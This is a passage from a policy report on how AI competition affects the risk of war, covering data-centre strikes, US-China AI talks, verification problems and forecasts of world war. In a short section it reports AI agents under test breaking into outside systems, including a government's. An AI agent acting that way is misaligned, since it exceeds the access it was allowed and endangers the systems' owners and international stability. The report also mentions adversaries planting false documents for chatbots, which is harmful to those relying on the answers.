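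In the ship incident, a branch of the US special operations forces misled itself, but an enemy could also cause such errors deliberately, for instance by planting false documents where a chatbot would find them. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned in August 2026 that adversaries' use of simple AI tools was undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

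### Iran's strikes on data centres

The war with Iran was also the first real test of how AI infrastructure withstands attack. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks and other customers lost service. Amazon builds its services to survive the loss of one group of data centres in a region, but the attack on the Emirates disabled two of the three groups there.

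The strikes on the data centres did not visibly escalate the war. American and Israeli forces were already bombing Iran, which was also attacking military bases, airports and energy sites across the Gulf. The data centres were a small share of Iran's targets, and the United States did not launch a separate campaign in response. In April the two sides announced a two-week ceasefire.

Iran's strikes on data centres are only weak evidence about an attack on data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the buildings it hit were in third countries. It was trying to hurt its enemies and their partners in a war that had already begun, not to prevent anyone from building AGI. Most past attacks on nuclear facilities also happened during wars already under way, so the strikes fit that pattern better than they fit the theory of preventive war.

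The attacks support one part of the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the claim that data centres above ground are easy to damage. Fairly cheap drones were enough, so an attacker doesn't need hypersonic missiles. But customers could move their software to other regions, and American AI development carried on.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

AI agents being tested at American companies have broken into outside systems, including a government's, as The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) and Biddle's article report. Xiao and colleagues worry that governments will increasingly mistake such failures for hostile acts, because it will be hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack.

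If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese military network, the company would call it an accident, but so would a government covering up an attack. Some companies have disclosed intrusions by their own agents, which makes that explanation easier to believe. A warning would help much more if China received it before discovering the intrusion. For that to happen, the company would have to notice the intrusion and quickly tell the US government, and the two governments would need a channel for passing on the warning.

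### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have discussed such a channel. They held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official dialogue then lapsed until the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to revive it. Unofficial contacts continued throughout, including talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The two institutions have held 14 rounds since 2019, some of them on what basic terms mean.

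After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The commitments so far differ in form:

| | What the two sides said | Form of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in each government's account of the meeting; not a treaty |
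| **May 2026** | Start an official dialogue on AI | A decision to hold talks, with no limits on AI |
| **September 2026** | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Announced by the United States; no limits on AI |

The 2024 statement is the firmest of these, but it probably required neither side to give up much, since no leader is known to have wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war. It also does not cover anything that happens before that decision. Xiao and colleagues consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. They suggest that the two countries review those systems step by step to identify where AI would be dangerous. They also suggest asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the statement's principle, and extending it to other weapons that serve as strong deterrents.

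Requiring human control would not have prevented the ship incident, because a person asked the chatbot the question and people decided to act on the answer. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, would have helped little because the chatbot was not a weapon. More useful measures would include requiring analysts to check AI-generated claims against independent sources and giving commanders a quick way to ask the other side about a suspicious ship.

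The talks are still a good sign, because governments that expected to fight over AI soon would have less reason to set up a way to explain accidents to each other. But a dialogue can lapse, as the first one did, and an announcement by one government does not bind the other. None of the commitments so far would slow the competition.

### Is China racing to AGI?

American companies and officials often justify moving quickly by saying that China will otherwise reach AGI first. The Wire China calls this story of an escalating race "powerful, yet misleading", and several specialists on Chinese policy agree. Kyle Chan of Brookings wrote in his April 2026 testimony to a congressional committee, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* cites the call for an "application-oriented approach" at a study session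 of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership.

American companies also have much more to spend on AI than Chinese companies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that four American companies alone have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. American export controls also limit the chips Chinese companies can buy.

Other evidence points toward a race. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and other Chinese technology leaders have said openly that their companies are pursuing AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes "AGI initiatives" in the city that expose AI to real-world problems. On this view, spreading AI through factories and public services is a way of developing AGI rather than an alternative to it.

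Part of the disagreement comes from the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or simply AI with many uses. When the Politburo called for attention to it in 2023, some readers saw an AGI programme and others saw support for chatbots. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but he also describes "China's pathway toward AGI", led mainly by practical applications. So the two camps disagree more about the goal of China's AI work than about the work itself.

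Public documents would not reveal a secret crash programme, and CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* warned that the United States lacked the means to follow Chinese work in enough detail. But such a programme would need an enormous number of chips, which China would find hard to obtain and to hide. The evidence suggests that Chinese companies are competing hard to build the best models, with their government's support, but the government is not making an all-out effort to build AGI. CNAS leaves open whether it ever will.

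This makes a preventive attack by China less likely for now. It lowers the risk from the United States less, because the United States could respond to a race that it only believes is happening. Chinese companies are a few months behind, so their government could join a race quickly if American behaviour convinced it that AGI was worth the effort.

### Why limits on AI are hard to verify

The two countries could reduce that risk by agreeing to limit the most dangerous AI, but each would want proof that the other was complying. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why such agreements are much harder to reach for some technologies than for others. The difficulty depends on how easily an inspector can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy.

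If a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need intrusive access to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used, that access exposes many unrelated secrets. An agreement therefore has to give each side enough access to detect violations but not so much that inspection becomes espionage, and for some technologies no level of access meets both conditions.

Military uses of AI are hard to verify because they can look like civilian uses and run on the same hardware. An intercontinental missile has no civilian use as a missile, and satellites can count the silos. A data centre could be training a medical model or a cyberweapon, and an inspector might need to examine the model, its training data and its code to tell which. Those are the things the owner most wants to keep from a rival. The same chips may also serve both banks and military planners.

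A limit on total computing power would be easier to check, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and need equipment that is visible from outside. But it would also restrict civilian AI, and governments still could not see what anyone was doing with the remaining computers. Researchers are working on ways to confirm how chips are being used without exposing the model, but governments could not yet rely on them for a treaty. Governments can more easily agree on a dialogue and an incident channel, since neither requires letting a rival into a data centre.

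## Forecasts and surveys of the chance of a world war

Several organisations have asked people how likely a world war or a nuclear catastrophe is. The answers range from 1 percent to more than 40 percent, mostly because the questions cover different events and periods. Hardly any of the questions mention AI.

### What each number measures

The highest figure for a world war comes from *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), a yearly survey by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In November and December 2025, the council asked 447 strategists and foresight specialists, about half of them American, whether they expected another world war within ten years, meaning a multifront conflict among great powers. IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* reports that 41.2 percent said yes and 58.8 percent said no. In the council's survey a year earlier, *Welcome to 2035*,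 40 percent said yes.

These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If all 447 people had thought a world war 45 percent likely, they could all reasonably have answered no. If "yes" means a chance of at least 50 percent and "no" means at most 50 percent, the respondents' average probability could be anything from 21 to 71 percent.

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts, 401 members of the public and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate probabilities. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. This differs from the chance of a world war, because a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could meet the threshold and a world war fought without nuclear weapons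 could not.

About 3,300 people have answered *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050* on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. *When will World War Three start*, a page for a related prediction market, reproduces the question's rules. At least 10 million people must die, and a country counts as involved only if it suffers or directly causes at least 1,000 deaths in the fighting. Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025) also lists a forecast for armed conflict between the United States and China. Metaculus-Partners and AlyssaStevens (2021) asked a similar question about Russia in *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050*.

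The last column of the table converts each probability to a ten-year period, assuming that the risk is the same every year.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Answer | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, late 2025 | 447 strategists | World war within ten years | 41% of respondents say yes | Not a probability |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Experts | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 2.4% |
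| | Superforecasters | Same | 1% | 0.5% |
| | The public | Same | 10% | 5% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Experts | 500 deaths in fighting between the US and China by 2030 | 10% | About 15% |
| | Superforecasters | Same | 6% | About 10% |
| Metaculus, live question | About 3,300 users | World war killing at least 10 million before 2050 | 22% | 10% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Users | At least 100 deaths in US-China conflict before 2050 | 49% | 24% |
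| Metaculus-Partners and AlyssaStevens | 413 users | US-Russia war before 2050 | 13.5% | 6% |

Polls of the public mostly measure worry. Williams and colleagues report that in February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, 34 percent of American adults thought a nuclear war "very likely" or "fairly likely" within ten years, and that 67 percent did two years later. Politis' *Politico Poll* reports that people in five Western countries, surveyed in February 2026 (2,000 in each country), felt much less secure than the year before and feared a global war by 2031. Such fears predate the current race for AGI. Maurer's *Millennials fear catastrophic war* (2020) reported that 54 percent of more than 16,000 young adults in 16 countries thought a nuclear attack likely within a decade.

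### Why the figures differ

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from how severe an event must be to count. A clash that killed 100 sailors would be enough for a yes on the Metaculus question about the United States and China, but the site's definition of a world war requires at least 10 million deaths. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) used an even lower threshold when it asked experts about 2026. They gave a crisis between China and Taiwan at least an even chance, but such a crisis could pass without any fighting.

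The Atlantic Council's strategists also seem to imagine a less destructive world war than nuclear experts do. Only 22 percent of them expect anyone to use a nuclear weapon in the next decade. So at least 19 percent must expect a world war without nuclear weapons, nearly half of those who expect a world war.

Some of the figures look closer together when they cover the same length of time. Metaculus' 22 percent becomes about 10 percent per decade, between the two starting points of 6 and 22 percent from the historical record of general wars.

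The choice of respondents matters too, since experts' and superforecasters' answers to the same question differed by a factor of five. Among the experts, a quarter put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5 percent or more. Experts with high estimates cited current conflicts, new military technologies and the decline of arms control, while those with low estimates cited the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 and doubted that a war would kill 10 million people. People who worry about nuclear war may also be more likely to study it professionally, which would raise the experts' median.

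### Forecasts that depend on AI

None of the forecasts described here compares the chance of war with and without an AI race, so none directly shows whether the race makes war more likely, though a few depend on AI in some other way.

Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III* comes closest to this report's subject. The forecast stood at 10 percent when 36 people had answered, and later at 8 percent. Whether 8 percent is high depends on how one reads the question. At the rate implied by the main Metaculus question, any five-year period has about a 5 percent chance of a world war. If the question covers only the five years after AGI, forecasters think those years are somewhat more dangerous than usual. Read literally, however, the question would also resolve yes if a war began before AGI. If AGI arrived in 2031, the question would cover about ten years, for which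 the usual rate gives 10 percent, and 8 percent would mean no added danger. With so few forecasters, the difference between 5 and 8 percent could also be noise.

The Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) asked whether nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI, and the combined forecast was 30 percent. If the same people would give both this forecast and the one for a world war, they think deterrence is much more likely to fail than a world war is to happen. Both forecasts could be right, because a state that had lost its deterrent might give in rather than fight.

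The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has better data, but on a different question. In May and June 2026 the institute, which also ran Williams and colleagues' study, asked AI experts for the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

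| Median expert's estimate | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | 67% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert also gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Subtracting the AI-related risk leaves about 5 percent for other causes. In the slow scenario, the AI-related risk of 2 percent is 30 percent of a total of roughly 7 percent, which also leaves about 5 percent. Subtracting medians gives only an approximate result, but the experts don't seem to think faster AI makes other catastrophes more likely.

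It is unclear how the experts would classify a war over AI. If China bombed American data centres and the conflict turned nuclear, one expert might call the result an AI-related catastrophe and another a nuclear war. Most wars would also fall far short of the threshold, because 10 percent of humanity is more than 800 million people. The forecasts are good evidence that experts expect faster AI to be more dangerous, but they give little indication of how much of that danger comes from war.

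*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that respondents to CFR's spring 2026 survey believed that putting AI into military systems makes great-power conflict more likely. Their reasons included rushed decisions, faster cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, offered five choices from "much less likely" to "much more likely", so the answers show the direction of the expected change but not its size. Respondents who thought AI raised the risk of war from 5 to 6 percent and those who thought it raised the risk from 5 to 20 percent could both have chosen "more likely". The survey also drew heavily on CFR members, and 84 percent of respondents who gave a location were in North America.

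Only one forecast explicitly makes AI the motive, and it is the least reliable. *AI Warning Signs*, a play-money market with very little trading, gave a 59 percent chance that before 2030 some country would attack or threaten another explicitly because of its advances in AI. A single threat would count, and governments threaten one another far more often than they fight.

Williams and colleagues asked participants how the risk of nuclear catastrophe would change if missile submarines became easier to detect, as AI might make them. The median participant would not have changed their forecast, perhaps because they expected navies to adapt. Yet the median expert expected a policy called "AI risk assessment" to reduce the risk by a fifth, and the median superforecaster expected it to do so by 7 percent. This indirect evidence suggests that the experts see AI as a real part of nuclear risk, though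 perhaps more through mistakes than through a disarming strike.

### Why an overall probability does not reveal AI's share

Let w₀ be the chance of a world war without an intense AI race, w₁ the chance with one, and q the probability that such a race happens. The overall chance of a world war is

w₀ + q(w₁ − w₀)

and the race is responsible for the second part, q(w₁ − w₀). Suppose q is 0.6, w₀ is 5 percent and w₁ is 7.5 percent. These numbers are only illustrative. The race then adds 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 percentage points, and the overall chance is 6.5 percent.

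A forecaster who reports only the 6.5 percent could hold very different views about AI. In each row below, the chance of an intense race is again 60 percent:

| View of the race | Chance of war without it | Chance of war with it | Overall chance | Added by the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 0 points |
| It makes war somewhat more likely | 5% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 1.5 points |
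| It is the main danger | 2% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 4.5 points |

Metaculus' 22 percent has the same limitation. The site lists "AGI/ASI coming soon" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) among the factors that make a world war more likely, but does not give the share of the 22 percent that this factor accounts for.

Changes in the forecast over time don't show whether AI has raised the risk either. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) recorded the same question at 20 percent in March 2022 and 22 percent in April, months before ChatGPT came out. It has since been as high as 25 percent. Because less time remains before 2050, 22 percent now implies a risk of about 1.1 percent a year, compared with 0.9 percent in 2022. AI could explain that small rise, but so could the war in Ukraine or higher military spending. AI could also have raised the risk by more while something else lowered it.

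Researchers could get the missing numbers by asking the kind of questions that Williams and colleagues asked about Taiwan. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 at 25 percent and thought an invasion would raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe from 5 percent to 11.5 percent, a factor of 2.3. If the overall risk is 5 percent, the risk without an invasion must be about 2.8 percent. By the formula above, the possibility of an invasion then adds 0.25 × (11.5 − 2.8), or about 2.2 of the 5 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but nobody has published even a rough estimate for an AI race.

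Such a calculation could still mislead. Williams and colleagues warn that their conditional forecasts don't measure causes, because participants reported how their estimates would change if they learned that an event was going to happen. If they learned of a coming invasion, they would also infer that relations between the United States and China had become much worse. They could infer the same from an intense AI race, so forecasters might give a high w₁ even if they thought the race itself was harmless. To isolate the race's effect, researchers could describe two futures with the same US-China relations and the same dispute over Taiwan, but different levels of competition over AI.

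### How accurate such forecasts are

Nobody has a track record of forecasting world wars, so evidence about accuracy has to come from other long-range questions. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A plausible reason is that a country usually needs years of visible work to build a bomb, while borders can change after a sudden collapse. A world war could follow either years of visible preparation or a sudden crisis.

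Older warnings are hard to score. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of 20 percent for a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong. The forecasts for 2045 will be even harder to judge. The experts gave a 95 percent chance that no nuclear catastrophe would happen by then, and the superforecasters gave 99 percent. If none happens, the result will be almost no evidence for either group, favouring the superforecasters by only 1.04 to 1.

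The forecasts can be checked for consistency before their target dates, and some are inconsistent with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* discusses a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. The median superforecaster in it gave a 1.8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10 percent by 2050. Two years later, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe about one-eightieth as large by 2045. The larger catastrophe can't be more likely than the smaller one, and extending the later forecast to 2050 would raise it only to about 1.2 percent. The two groups may have included different people, and the tournament took place in the first year of the war in Ukraine. Even so, a difference of one percentage point between such forecasts may mean very little.

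The share of the Atlantic Council's respondents who expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years fell from 48 to 22 percent in one year, while the share who expected a world war hardly changed. A ten-year risk rarely halves that quickly, so respondents were probably reacting in part to recent news.

Superforecasters have a good record on ordinary political questions, which is a reason to take their low estimates of nuclear risk seriously. Their record on AI is worse. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in the 2022 tournament they gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6 percent. That comparison leaves out advances that did not happen, on which low probabilities would have scored well. But people who expected AI to improve slowly had little reason to think it would affect the chance of war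 by 2045, so the superforecasters' 1 percent estimate may leave out much of any risk AI adds.
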